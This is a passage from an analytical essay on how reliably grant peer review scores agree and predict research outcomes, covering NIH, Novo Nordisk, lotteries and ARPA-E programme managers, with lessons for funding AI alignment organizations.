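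Later estimates are similar when figures for a single reviewer and figures for an average of reviewers are compared separately. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel analysed 23,414 reviews from the Austrian Science Fund in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (2012). The ICC for a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities, and the reliability of the average ranged from 0.38 to 0.55. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee collected earlier results and added their own from NIH in *When zero may not be zero* (2021). Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues assembled the largest dataset, from four Norwegian funders, in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026).

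| Funder | Proposals | ICC, one reviewer | Reliability of the average (reviewers) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about 4) | Erosheva and colleagues, from a 1991 study |
| Australian Research Council, top 78% of proposals | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 (about 4) | Erosheva and colleagues, from two studies |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8) | Mutz and colleagues |
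| NIH | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) | Erosheva and colleagues |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3.5–4.7) | Hesselberg and colleagues |

How good these numbers are depends partly on the threshold. Erosheva and colleagues call 0.61 good, following a rule of thumb from psychological testing, while Hesselberg and colleagues require 0.75 and calculate that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it. By either standard, one reviewer's score for a proposal poorly predicts another's.

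The Norwegian study also tried to explain the disagreement. Its authors published their predictions before they analysed the data, which came to 134,991 reviews, or 89,284 after exclusions. On a scale from 1 to 7, a reviewer's score was on average 0.57 points away from the mean score for the same application. Few of the factors they tested changed that figure much:

- Reviewers picked for their expertise in the subject disagreed 15 percent *more* than others. The authors had predicted that they would disagree less.
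- Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, a gap equal to 13 percent of the average.
- It fell by about 12 percent over ten years, and was 6 percent lower among reviewers whose role called for an in-depth review.
- The reviewers' mix of ages and genders, and the spread of grant sizes within a programme, each made a difference of 1 or 2 percent.
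- The size of the grant and the share of young reviewers made no detectable difference.

Most of the disagreement comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular applications. Rescaling each reviewer's scores to remove harshness and leniency would reduce it by only about 1.5 percent, so a funder can't fix the problem by identifying the harsh reviewers.

### Why one study found no agreement at all

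*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reported the most pessimistic result. The study replicated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree in their scores or written critiques, and they translated a given number of strengths and weaknesses into different scores. The estimated ICC was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval whose upper bound was 0.14.

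However, NIH had funded all 25 applications, some of them after revision. Range restriction lowers reliability just as it lowers predictive validity, because reviewers have little variation to agree about when proposals are similar. In Erosheva and colleagues' NIH data, the ICC was 0.34 across all applications but fell to zero when they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds. This overstates the effect somewhat, since they selected applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Pier and colleagues avoided this problem by using new reviewers.

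Both results can be right. NIH reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones to some extent, but they may be unable to rank the strong ones. In that case, their scores would be little help to a funder with money for only a tenth of its applicants, because it has to choose mostly among the strong ones.

Discussion among reviewers doesn't obviously help. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides for a talk, reports agreement in mock panels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After the meetings, it rose to 0.67 *within* panels, but agreement *between* panels was −0.05. The members of each panel had moved closer to one another's views, but a different panel would have reached a different conclusion. A grantmaking team that reaches a unanimous decision through discussion should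 therefore not count it as several independent votes.

### The Marie Curie exception

Reviewers for the Marie Curie Actions, an EU programme of research fellowships and training networks, seem to agree much more. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) studied 24,897 proposals with three reviewers each and found an ICC of 0.67. For the median proposal, the reviewers' scores differed from their mean by an average of only 5.4 points out of 100.

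Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. The 0.67 is probably the reliability of the three reviewers' average, because any two reviewers' scores on the same criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. If so, the reliability of a single reviewer is about 0.40, slightly higher than anything in the table. The gap in points is also small partly because the final scores cluster tightly, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 11. Reviewers can give similar scores without being able to tell proposals apart. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the smallest gaps of the four and also the lowest ICC.

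The kind of proposal may explain some of the rest. More than four-fifths were for individual fellowships, where reviewers judge one researcher and one project in a standard format. Reviewers disagreed more about training networks and partnerships with industry, which are more like a plan for a new research institute. The programme's fixed criteria and weights might also explain some of the agreement, but the evidence for this is weak because reviewers apparently formed an overall impression and scored the criteria to match. Each reviewer's scores on different criteria correlated at 0.56 to 0.74, much more strongly than different reviewers' scores on the same criterion.

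### Easier to reject than to choose

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) examined 725 biomedical applications, each with two reviewers, and drew a hypothetical funding line that 15 percent of the applications passed on their average score. The two reviewers agreed on which side of the line an application belonged 81 to 82 percent of the time for applications below it, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time for those above it.

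The reviewers agreed about rejections mainly because each of them rejected most applications, not because they were especially good at spotting bad ones. The percentages imply that a typical reviewer put about 18 percent of applications above the line. Two reviewers who each picked 18 percent at random would both reject 67 percent of all applications and both accept 3 percent. The real pairs both rejected about 69 percent and both accepted about 5 percent.

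In raw points, reviewers disagree more about weak proposals than strong ones. The gap between two scores in Gallo and colleagues' data was about 1.0 for applications below the line and 0.6 for those above it, and Pina and colleagues found the same pattern. But weak proposals also vary more in quality, from slightly disappointing to hopeless, and reviewers are better at distinguishing among them than among strong proposals. When Erosheva and colleagues started from the worst-scoring applications, the ICC rose above zero once they had included about 45 percent of the total. When they started from the best-scoring, they had to include about 70 percent.

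### Attempts to raise agreement

The Foundation Dam tested whether feedback would make its reviewers agree more. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, randomly assigned 42 reviewers to two groups. One group received two reports comparing each reviewer's scoring with the committee's, and the other received one report on the committee as a whole. By the following year, the average gap between two reviewers' scores on a ten-point scale had fallen from 2.2 to 1.9 with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general feedback. The two changes did not differ significantly. No group went without feedback, so the trial can't show whether both kinds of feedback helped a little or neither did. Of the 18 reviewers with individual feedback who answered a survey, 17 wanted it again.

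Training looked far more promising in an earlier experiment, in which participants only matched descriptions to points on a rating scale and didn't review any proposals. An 11-minute training video raised the ICC from 0.61 to 0.89. People can evidently learn what each score means and still disagree about which score a proposal deserves.

Adding reviewers would help more dependably than either. With an ICC of 0.2, going from three reviewers to six raises the reliability of the average score from 0.43 to 0.60 but doubles the work.

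### Does disagreement mean poor prediction?

Critics of peer review often argue that reviewers can't predict anything if they can't agree with each other. The evidence review *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) accepts that systematic unreliability would severely undermine the case for using peer review.

Low reliability limits predictive validity. If reviewers are drawn at random and their errors are independent, their scores cannot correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of the scores' reliability. With an ICC of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.45 for one reviewer, 0.65 for three and 0.85 for ten. Three reviewers who disagree this much could therefore still reach a validity of 0.5, enough to triple the value of the portfolio in the earlier example of 100 applicants. Their actual validity could also be well below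 the ceiling.

Disagreement can also come from reviewers who know different things. Suppose a proposal's value is the sum of how sound its mathematics is and how easily a developer could use the result, and that these two qualities are unrelated and vary equally. A mathematician judges the first perfectly and ignores the second, and an engineer does the reverse. Their scores are uncorrelated, but their average ranks the proposals perfectly, and another mathematician and engineer would produce the same ranking. The Spearman–Brown formula would wrongly give that average a reliability of zero, because it treats reviewers as interchangeable. To find out whether a deliberately mixed panel is reliable, a funder would have to give the same proposals to a second panel with the same mix.

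Harnad argued on similar grounds that some disagreement is informative and even essential to science. It's unclear from the records of real reviewers how much of their disagreement is informative. The reviewers in Pier and colleagues' study noticed different strengths and weaknesses, which could mean that they had complementary knowledge or that they picked out points haphazardly. The poor agreement between mock panels is some evidence against the first explanation, although those panels also scored a narrow range of applications, which could have lowered their agreement. Disputed proposals may also be more likely to become great successes, and ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, has funded some proposals partly because reviewers disagreed about them.

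High agreement can also mislead. Suppose half of the variance in reviewers' shared judgment reflects real quality and the other half reflects a shared liking for well-known founders. Adding reviewers moves the reliability of their average score toward 1, but the average's correlation with real quality never rises above 0.71.

### Where experts dispute the whole approach

Alignment researchers disagree about which approaches can work at all, as well as about the quality of particular plans. Suppose half the qualified referees think mathematical guarantees for neural networks are feasible and give a strong theory proposal 8 out of 10, while the other half think such guarantees are impossible and give it 2. If three referees are drawn at random, a quarter of the time they will all come from the same camp, and the average score will be either 8 or 2. With thirty referees, the average will be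 near 5, the same score as a proposal that every referee considers mediocre. The larger panel gives a more reliable score, but that score reflects the mix of opinion among the referees about whether the approach can work.

A funder could ask referees separately whether an approach can work and whether, if it can, the group is likely to make progress with it. Referees from both camps can answer the second question, and they may well agree on it more often, though none of these studies tested that. The first question is a decision about how to divide the budget among rival theories, and averaging the answers into each proposal's score hides that decision.

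In Gallo and colleagues' data, reviewers who rated themselves most expert in an application's subject scored it more harshly than those who rated themselves least expert, by 0.84 points on a five-point scale. This suggests that specialists don't generally favor proposals in their own area. However, these were biomedical reviewers, in fields whose basic methods few of their colleagues reject. An alignment theorist might be hard on the details of a theory proposal and still rate it far higher than someone who thinks the whole programme is bound to fail.

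A funder in such a small field can't get twelve independent readers for every proposal, but it can measure how much its decisions depend on who reads them. Two grantmakers could each score the same 100 proposals, including weak ones, before discussing them or seeing each other's notes. If their scores correlated at 0.3, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.47, which is wide but enough to rule out both chance and close agreement. A senior colleague's approval of a finished recommendation isn't an independent judgment, because the colleague has already read the first grantmaker's case for the grant.

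## Do review scores predict what the funded research achieves?

Reviewers who often disagree may still favor the better proposals on average. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on NIH's main research grant, the R01, which typically pays for one project for up to five years. They compare what a grant produced with its *percentile score*, the percentage of applications before the same panel that scored at least as well, so lower is better.

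### The dispute over NIH grants

In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha matched 137,215 R01 grants from 1980 to 2008 to the papers and patents they produced. A review score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. It was also associated with 22 percent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 percent published that year, so the association was strongest for the rarest successes.

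A panel could get results like these just by favoring people with impressive records, without learning anything from the proposals. Li and Agha tested this by comparing grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year. A score one standard deviation worse went with about 20 percent fewer citations, or 15 percent fewer after they controlled for the applicant's publication history. Also controlling for career stage, earlier grants and the rank of the applicant's institution left the figure at 15 percent. About three-quarters of the association therefore came from something that a CV doesn't show, which could be the quality of the idea or a good reputation among colleagues that no database records.

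Fang and colleagues doubted that this finding applied to present-day decisions, because many grants in the dataset had scores beyond the 40th percentile and would not have been competitive by 2016, when NIH was much more selective. They kept the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better and tested whether scores still predicted citations. The correlation was only about 0.09, so scores accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in citations. If one grant were drawn at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 17 percent never received a citation.

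Fang and colleagues cite two earlier analyses at individual NIH institutes that found no correlation between scores and output. One covered just over 400 renewals at the general medical sciences institute, and the other covered 1,492 grants at the heart, lung and blood institute. The first was too small to rule out a weak correlation, since a sample of 400 would miss a correlation of 0.09 more often than not. Another analysis at the general medical sciences institute, with 789 grants, did find a moderate correlation.

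The second study was large enough, but *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (2018), a review of this literature, points out that it measured each grant's output per dollar rather than its total output. A study of 1,755 grants at the mental health institute did the same and also found no association. A later analysis of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants found a modest relationship between scores and highly cited papers, but the relationship disappeared when the researchers divided by the grants' cost.

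It isn't obvious whether total output or output per dollar is the better measure. A funder with a fixed budget should care about output per dollar, and if well-scored grants produce more only because they are larger, the scores contain no useful information. But some research suggests that larger grants yield less per dollar, so dividing by cost may penalize good projects for being expensive.

### How both sides can be right

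Li and Agha measured how steeply average output falls as scores get worse, while Fang and colleagues emphasized how widely individual grants vary around that average. Average output can fall steeply even when individual grants vary widely, and both happen in these data.

In Fang and colleagues' own analysis, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. At that rate, a grant at the 10th percentile would get 96 fewer citations than one at zero, about a third of the average of 291 for all grants in the original dataset. The standard deviation across those grants was 574, so a difference of 96 is hard to see when comparing two grants, but it adds up for an agency that makes thousands of them. The slope may be somewhat too steep, because later grants tend to have better scores, as funding became scarcer, and citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004.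 These trends can't explain the whole association, though, because scores predicted citations no less strongly when Li and Agha compared only grants from the same panel and year.

The two analyses also roughly agree about where the scores are informative. In Fang and colleagues' citation figures, only grants with percentile scores of 2 or better stood out from all the lower-ranked ones. In Li and Agha's, grants near zero produced 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1 percent than grants near the 10th percentile. The average grant produced about 0.05 such papers in total. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. NIH panels can apparently recognize a few exceptional applications but can't do much to rank the very good ones.

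These results don't show how well scores predict outcomes across all applicants, because they cover only the narrow range of scores that were funded (range restriction). Correcting the correlation of 0.09 with the usual formula would give about 0.4, which is probably too high. The formula assumes that citations keep falling at the same rate as scores get worse, but at 9.6 citations per point they would reach zero before the 50th percentile.

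Lindner and Nakamura also object to using citations as the outcome measure. Scientists often cite a paper because it supports their argument, and striking results attract more citations than equally relevant studies with small or null effects. A panel that marked down overblown claims might therefore choose better science and still look worse by this measure.

### What studies outside NIH found

*External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* covers 48 studies from several countries. Of those that compared funded with unfunded applicants, 91 percent found at least some predictive validity, as did 71 percent of the rest. Many of the effects were small, and several studies suggested that reviewers can separate poor proposals from better ones but can't rank the best.

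The 91 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the money may have helped the winners. A French study in the review followed 481 clinical research projects. Those that won funding were much more likely to start, but among projects that started, funding made no difference to whether they were finished or how many publications they produced. An evaluator who counted publications from all 481 would have credited the reviewers with a difference that arose because more of the funded projects started.

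Some of the studies show how often reviewers wrongly accept or reject applicants. In a study of applicants for European molecular biology fellowships and young investigator awards, 26 to 37 percent of those accepted later did worse than the median, while 32 to 48 percent of those rejected did well. The review also reanalyses 227 biomedical grants, a third of which led to no publications. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the unproductive grants had a median score of 1.9 and the productive ones 1.7.

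Most of this research measures papers and citations, and only a quarter of the 48 studies used more than one kind of outcome. One exception, a study of 2,744 Spanish health research grants, found that the original scores significantly predicted the ratings later peer reviewers gave the results. Peer review of the results is closer to how someone might judge an alignment organization, although a funder would want to know whether the later reviewers had seen the original scores.

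More recent evidence from machine learning is also mildly favorable. In Wang's 2026 study of rejected conference papers, choosing by reviewers' scores did better than a lottery. But those reviewers read finished papers, which are much easier to forecast from than plans.

### Does it help to know the subject?

NIH's panel scores can't show whether some reviewers forecast better than others. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) used individual reviewers' scores from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. The data cover 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals by 72 reviewers between 2012 and 2018. The study used a language model to measure how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's own publications, and counted the closest quarter of evaluations as expert. Results were available only for funded proposals,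 so the study used a statistical correction for the missing ones. The correction assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals get funded but is unrelated to how good the research turns out to be.

All the reviewers' scores combined were weakly associated with citations and predicted almost nothing else. The experts' scores were much better predictors. When an expert ranked a proposal one fifth lower, the funded project produced about 18 percent fewer publications and 46 percent fewer citations. (The paper gives 63 percent for citations because it treats a log-scale coefficient as a percentage.) Other reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with either outcome.

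Being eminent did not make up for not knowing the subject. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over what the foundation funded, but their scores were no more predictive than other reviewers' scores. A funder may be making the same mistake if it asks a famous computer scientist to assess an alignment agenda they don't know well.

Franzoni and colleagues also measured the size of reviewers' errors by sorting both scores and outcomes into fifths and counting how many fifths apart they were. When experts put a proposal in the top fifth, its citations were 2.2 fifths away on average, slightly worse than the 2.0 for other reviewers. When experts put a proposal in the bottom fifth, the average error was only 0.8 fifths, compared with 2.1 for other reviewers. Franzoni and colleagues conclude that experts' low scores are generally accurate but their high scores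 are often far off.

Both parts of this conclusion need some caution. About half of the evaluations of funded proposals were in the top fifth, but only a fifth of the outcomes can be, so even if reviewers had ranked the funded proposals perfectly, their top scores would have been off by about 0.8 on average. The measure therefore exaggerates how wrong positive opinions are, though this doesn't by itself explain why experts' positive opinions were less accurate. There is little evidence on negative opinions, because the foundation seldom funded anything an expert disliked. Only 14 of the 682 expert evaluations of funded proposals were in the lowest two fifths.

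A specialist's objection may still deserve more weight than a specialist's praise. One flaw can be enough to make a project fail, and someone who knows the methods may be able to identify it. To predict a success, the same person has to judge that the plan has no such flaw, that the team will execute it well and that other people will care about the result. Li and Agha's results seem to point the other way, since scores in their data were most informative at the top and better scores weren't associated with fewer little-cited papers. But NIH had already rejected most weak applications, so data on the funded grants can't show how well it screened them out.

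For a funder of young alignment organizations, this suggests asking specialists for specific reasons a plan would fail, and checking those reasons. For example, if a specialist objects that a proof technique can't handle the networks it is supposed to cover, another mathematician can verify the objection.

### Do divided panels find the long shots?

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* studied 227 funded biomedical applications, with a median of ten reviewers each. The applications with the best average scores received about twice as many citations as was normal for their field and year. Disagreement among reviewers, measured by the standard deviation and the range of the scores, had no association with citations. Some funders see disagreement as a sign of a risky idea with a large potential payoff. If the disputed applications had been a mixture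 of great successes and failures, their citations would have varied more than those of other applications, but they did not.

However, the study leaves out the most interesting cases, in which a funder backs an application that only one reviewer strongly supports. Such an application would have had too poor an average score to win a grant. Nearly all the disagreement in this sample came from one or more reviewers disliking an application that the others liked, so the study shows only that this kind of dissent isn't a sign of exceptional research.

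*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) discusses this reliance on average scores as one explanation for why agencies seem to prefer safe projects. Some review systems try to avoid relying on the average by giving each panel member a wildcard, which they can use to get one application funded whatever the others think of it. An alignment funder could do the same and record which grants came from wildcards. After enough wildcard grants, the funder could check whether they produced more than their share of the great successes.

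### Are reviewers biased against novelty?

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment within a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 short proposals, all about endocrine disease, which gave 2,130 scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants didn't know one another's identities.

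Reviewers scored proposals more harshly when the proposals were closer to their own field. The closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones, and because proposals were assigned at random, the distance must have caused the difference. The effect is large enough to influence who gets funded, since ranking proposals by their closest reviewers' scores instead of everyone's average would have moved each one by more than 30 places on average. The Novo Nordisk experts were slightly more generous than other reviewers, but the foundation didn't assign proposals at random, so those experts may have received better ones.

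The study measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of the medical keywords describing it had never appeared together in the published literature. Among otherwise similar proposals, the most novel scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty improved the score.

This is weaker evidence than the result on distance, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The estimate comes from 689 scores of roughly 50 proposals, and it depends heavily on statistical adjustments for the topic, the applicant's record and features of the text. Without them, the penalty was only about a quarter of a point and could easily have been due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments isolate the effect of novelty, but with so few proposals, many other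 explanations remain possible.

The experiment also doesn't show that reviewers were mistaken, because it has no data on what the research achieved. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel proposals might have lower expected value. A funder who hopes for rare successes would also want to know whether such proposals are more likely to produce one, even if their average value is lower. Li and Agha's results suggest that panels can recognize some of this potential, since grants with better scores produced more papers in the top 0.1 percent. But their data include only proposals that NIH funded, so their analysis couldn't detect whether panels had rejected the most radical ideas.

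Some young alignment organizations propose work that departs much further from existing research than a new combination of keywords does. All 150 proposals were for medical research and used its standard vocabulary. A group that wants to apply an unfamiliar branch of mathematics to neural networks may face a larger penalty, and its referees will find it harder to tell a good version of the idea from a bad one.

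### The case for a partial lottery

If reviewers can't rank the strongest applications, a funder could ask them only to identify which are good enough, and then choose among those by lottery. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, propose this for NIH. If NIH could fund 10 percent of applications, reviewers would choose a pool of perhaps the best 20 to 30 percent, and a computer would pick the winners at random. Applicants in the pool who weren't picked could enter the next draw four months later without rewriting anything. New investigators could have a separate draw with better odds.

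Besides sparing reviewers an impossible task, the draw would limit the power of a single hostile reviewer, who can block an application when only one in ten succeeds. It would also reduce the influence of favoritism toward friends, famous institutions and established fields on who wins, although favoritism could still affect who gets into the pool. Losing applicants might find bad luck easier to accept than a verdict on their work. Fang and Casadevall consider fairness the main advantage and expect only some cost savings.

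They also compare grant reviewers to fund managers, who rarely beat the stock market for long. The comparison is not very good. Picking stocks is hard partly because prices already reflect what other investors know, so even a well-informed buyer seldom finds a bargain. Grant applications have no market price, so a reviewer who recognizes a good one can fund it at the same cost as a bad one.

A stronger reply is that ranking would increase citations. If a funder can afford half of the best 20 percent of applications, the slopes in the two NIH analyses imply that funding the half with better scores would yield roughly 10 to 15 percent more citations than choosing by lottery. The NIH center that runs the reviews cost $110 million a year when Fang and Casadevall wrote, less than half a percent of the agency's budget of about $30 billion. Reviewers' and applicants' time costs more than that, but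 a lottery would still require applications and a first round of review. If only citations mattered, the ranking would probably be worthwhile. The better argument for a lottery is that citations don't measure what the funder wants, or that fairness and variety are worth some loss of output.

As a compromise, the funder could automatically support the few applications that every reviewer considers outstanding, and draw lots among those that only some reviewers rate highly. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* describes a scheme of this kind. It would still fund the top few percentiles, where NIH scores seem most informative, and would give proposals that only one reviewer strongly supports a chance they don't get when scores are averaged.

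New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants when Fang and Casadevall published their proposal. This shows that a public funder can run a lottery, but not that lotteries lead to better research. To find that out, the council would have to track the work of both the applicants who won the lottery and those who lost.

Alignment funders that can't evaluate every plausible proposal could also choose at random which ones to investigate. This would be at least as fair as never getting to some of them, and the groups they didn't investigate would form a random comparison group.

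### From established laboratories to new organizations

Most applicants in the NIH studies had laboratories, students and the support of a university. Of the grants that Li and Agha studied, 44 percent were renewals, so the panel could see what the project had already achieved. A new alignment organization has no earlier results as a group, and its plan is more likely to change once it has hired people, so a score given at the start would probably predict less than the NIH scores did.

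But the applicants to an alignment funder probably vary more in quality than NIH's. Scientists who apply for an R01 have usually completed a doctorate, published papers and competed for a university post. An open call for founders can attract anyone from a leading researcher to someone who has misunderstood the problem. Reviewers should find it easier to rank such a mixed group, so their scores could have higher validity across all applicants than NIH scores do, even if the reviewers were no better than NIH's at choosing among the finalists.

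Two studies described in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* are a little closer to judging new ventures. In one, reviewers scored 69 early- and mid-stage security technologies for the US Department of Defense, and the scores only weakly predicted commercial success two to three years later. The other followed a Swedish programme that gave large six-year grants for research with industrial uses. The winners created more spin-off companies and patents than the unsuccessful applicants, but the sample was small and the grants themselves may have caused the difference.

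Finding suitable reviewers may be the hardest part to transfer from biomedicine to alignment. In the Danish study, only reviewers who had worked on closely related subjects made useful forecasts, and biomedicine has many such people. Alignment has far fewer, and most of them have some tie to the applicants. A funder who excludes everyone with such a tie may be left with reviewers who predict very little, like the non-experts in the Danish study.

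## Do programme managers choose better than review panels?

A funder can hire a few technical experts as programme managers and let them choose what to fund, instead of relying on outside reviewers. The best-known agency to do this is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Department of Defense founded in 1958. By 2018, its roughly 100 programme managers oversaw about $3 billion a year. ARPA-E, which has funded high-risk energy research since 2009, copied much of DARPA's method and has let researchers study its internal records.

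### How the DARPA model works

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how ARPA-style agencies hire programme managers. The agencies recruit scientists and engineers from universities, companies or elsewhere in government for three to five years, outside the usual civil service rules. Because the managers soon leave, they have little reason to build up a record of safe choices.

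The new manager then designs a programme around a technical problem that other funders have neglected. At ARPA-E, where managers are called program directors, this can take up to 18 months of a three-year term. The director talks to researchers, holds workshops, defends the idea against colleagues' criticism and sets a target. A 2010 programme on storing electricity for the grid considered only technologies with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. A typical programme might divide $30 million among ten teams.

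DARPA's managers can choose teams without outside review. ARPA-E collects outside reviews, but its program directors don't have to follow them. Applicants usually send a short concept paper first, and ARPA-E encourages a minority of them to write a full proposal. Outside experts score and comment on the proposals, the applicants reply, and the program director recommends which to fund. The head of the agency makes the final decision and nearly always follows the recommendation.

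Before work starts, the director and the team negotiate milestones, some of which determine whether the project continues. They then meet at least once a quarter. The director can change the milestones, extend the project, adjust its budget or recommend stopping it.

In the 1960s and 1990s, DARPA mostly funded good people and gave them freedom, while its directors in the mid-1970s and from 2001 to 2008 emphasized milestones and go/no-go reviews. DARPA successes cited in favor of strict milestones may therefore come from a period when it used them less.

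### What famous successes leave out

Historians give DARPA some of the credit for the internet, the personal computer and the laser. The evidence on how it chose its projects comes mostly from interviews, oral histories and case studies. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever had access to its internal archives.

Famous cases can't give a success rate, because they leave out the projects that failed. They also don't show what would have happened under a different choice. For example, Robert Taylor, a DARPA programme manager, commissioned the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He passed over Raytheon for a team that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which he considered a better cultural fit. The network succeeded, but nobody knows whether Raytheon would have built one just as good.

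Great successes are also too rare to count over a few years. ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). If one project in a thousand transforms an industry, the chance that none of the 471 would do so is 62 percent. If the agency were twice as good at picking transformative projects, the chance would still be 39 percent. Arati Prabhakar, then director of DARPA, told the National Academies committee that there are "no viable metrics for judging success" at agencies of this kind.

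### Which proposals ARPA-E's directors chose

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the directors' choices with those that reviewers' scores would have produced. It uses 1,216 full proposals to ARPA-E's targeted programmes between 2009 and 2015, of which the agency selected 31 percent. On average, three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its potential impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan.

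For each programme, the hypothetical cut-off was the mean score that would have admitted as many proposals as the director selected. In a programme on batteries for electric vehicles, the director selected nine proposals, so the cut-off was the ninth-highest mean score. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent had scored below their programme's cut-off and would not have been selected by score alone. If the scores had played no part in selection, the figure would have been about 69 percent.

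A second review panel might have departed from the first panel's ranking almost as often as ARPA-E's directors did. The spread of scores in this study implies that a proposal's average review score had a reliability of a little under 0.5, similar to that at other agencies. If two panels with that reliability each picked the top 31 percent of proposals, about half of the second panel's picks would fall below the first panel's cut-off. But the directors had read the first panel's reviews, so if they had no firm views of their own, they would probably have agreed with it more often than a new panel would.

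The typical director apparently went along with most of the reviewers, but gave some extra weight to the most favorable one and disregarded the least favorable. Among proposals to the same programme with the same lowest score, an extra point from the most favorable reviewer was associated with a chance of selection 16 percentage points higher. An extra point from the least favorable reviewer made no detectable difference. When Goldstein and Kearney also included the median score, it mattered about three times as much as the highest score.

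Goldstein and Kearney also tested whether 15 words in reviewers' comments, such as "innovative", "risky" and "unproven", predicted selection. Only "creative" did once they took the mean score into account. If one of three reviewers called a proposal creative, it was about 13 percentage points more likely to be selected than other proposals with the same score. This could be a fluke, because the word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, and independent tests of 15 irrelevant words would have a 14 percent chance of producing at least one result this significant.

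In interviews, several directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. They sometimes discounted reviews from people who worked far from the subject or were known to be harsh. They also wanted a mix of approaches, and a reviewer who sees only a few proposals can't judge what each would add to the mix. The battery programme, for instance, backed new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. A director could therefore sensibly choose a proposal that wasn't among the best on its own.

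### How the low-scoring projects turned out

Goldstein and Kearney then checked whether each of the 165 projects had led to a publication, a patent application or some *market engagement*, such as private investment, a new company or a product. They compared low-scoring projects with the rest, allowing for programme, type of organization and initial award size. They repeated the comparison with cut-offs based on the lowest and highest scores instead of the mean. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error calculated from their standard errors.

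| Outcome | All projects | Low mean score | Low minimum score | Low maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 45% | −6 (±15) | −2 (±17) | +7 (±14) |
| Patent application | 42% | +3 (±23) | −14 (±13) | −5 (±16) |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3 (±17) | +1 (±15) | +7 (±18) |
| At least one of these | 75% | +4 (±14) | −11 (±12) | +5 (±13) |
| All three | 8% | −2 (±15) | −4 (±10) | +5 (±12) |

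Projects with low mean scores did about as well as the others. But projects that at least one reviewer had rated poorly by the programme's standards were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application, and perhaps less likely to produce anything at all. With 15 comparisons, one or two would look this different by chance. Still, the result fits the Danish evidence that experts' objections are more accurate than their praise. ARPA-E's directors seem to have disregarded the objections.

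The last column shows no sign that an enthusiastic reviewer predicts success, which weakens the case for choosing projects because they have a champion. Projects with a low maximum score by the standards of their programme had no strong supporter among the reviewers, yet they did no worse than projects that had one. The program director may have been the champion in those cases.

### Why this doesn't show that directors beat panels

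When a director overrules a panel, a low-scoring proposal takes the place of a high-scoring one. Checking whether the director was right requires comparing the results of both proposals. Goldstein and Kearney couldn't do this because ARPA-E never funded the rejected high scorers. They could only compare the funded low scorers with high scorers that the directors had also liked.

Equal results in that comparison can have opposite explanations. The directors may have picked out the low-scoring proposals that the reviewers had underrated. But low-scoring and high-scoring proposals would also do equally well if neither reviewers nor directors could predict anything. The result does count against a third possibility, that the scores are highly informative and the directors override them on a whim, because then the low-scoring proposals should have done much worse.

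Even this conclusion is tentative, because the estimates are imprecise. The true difference in publications could be anywhere from 20 points in the high scorers' favor to 9 points in the low scorers' favor. The range is wider for patent applications.

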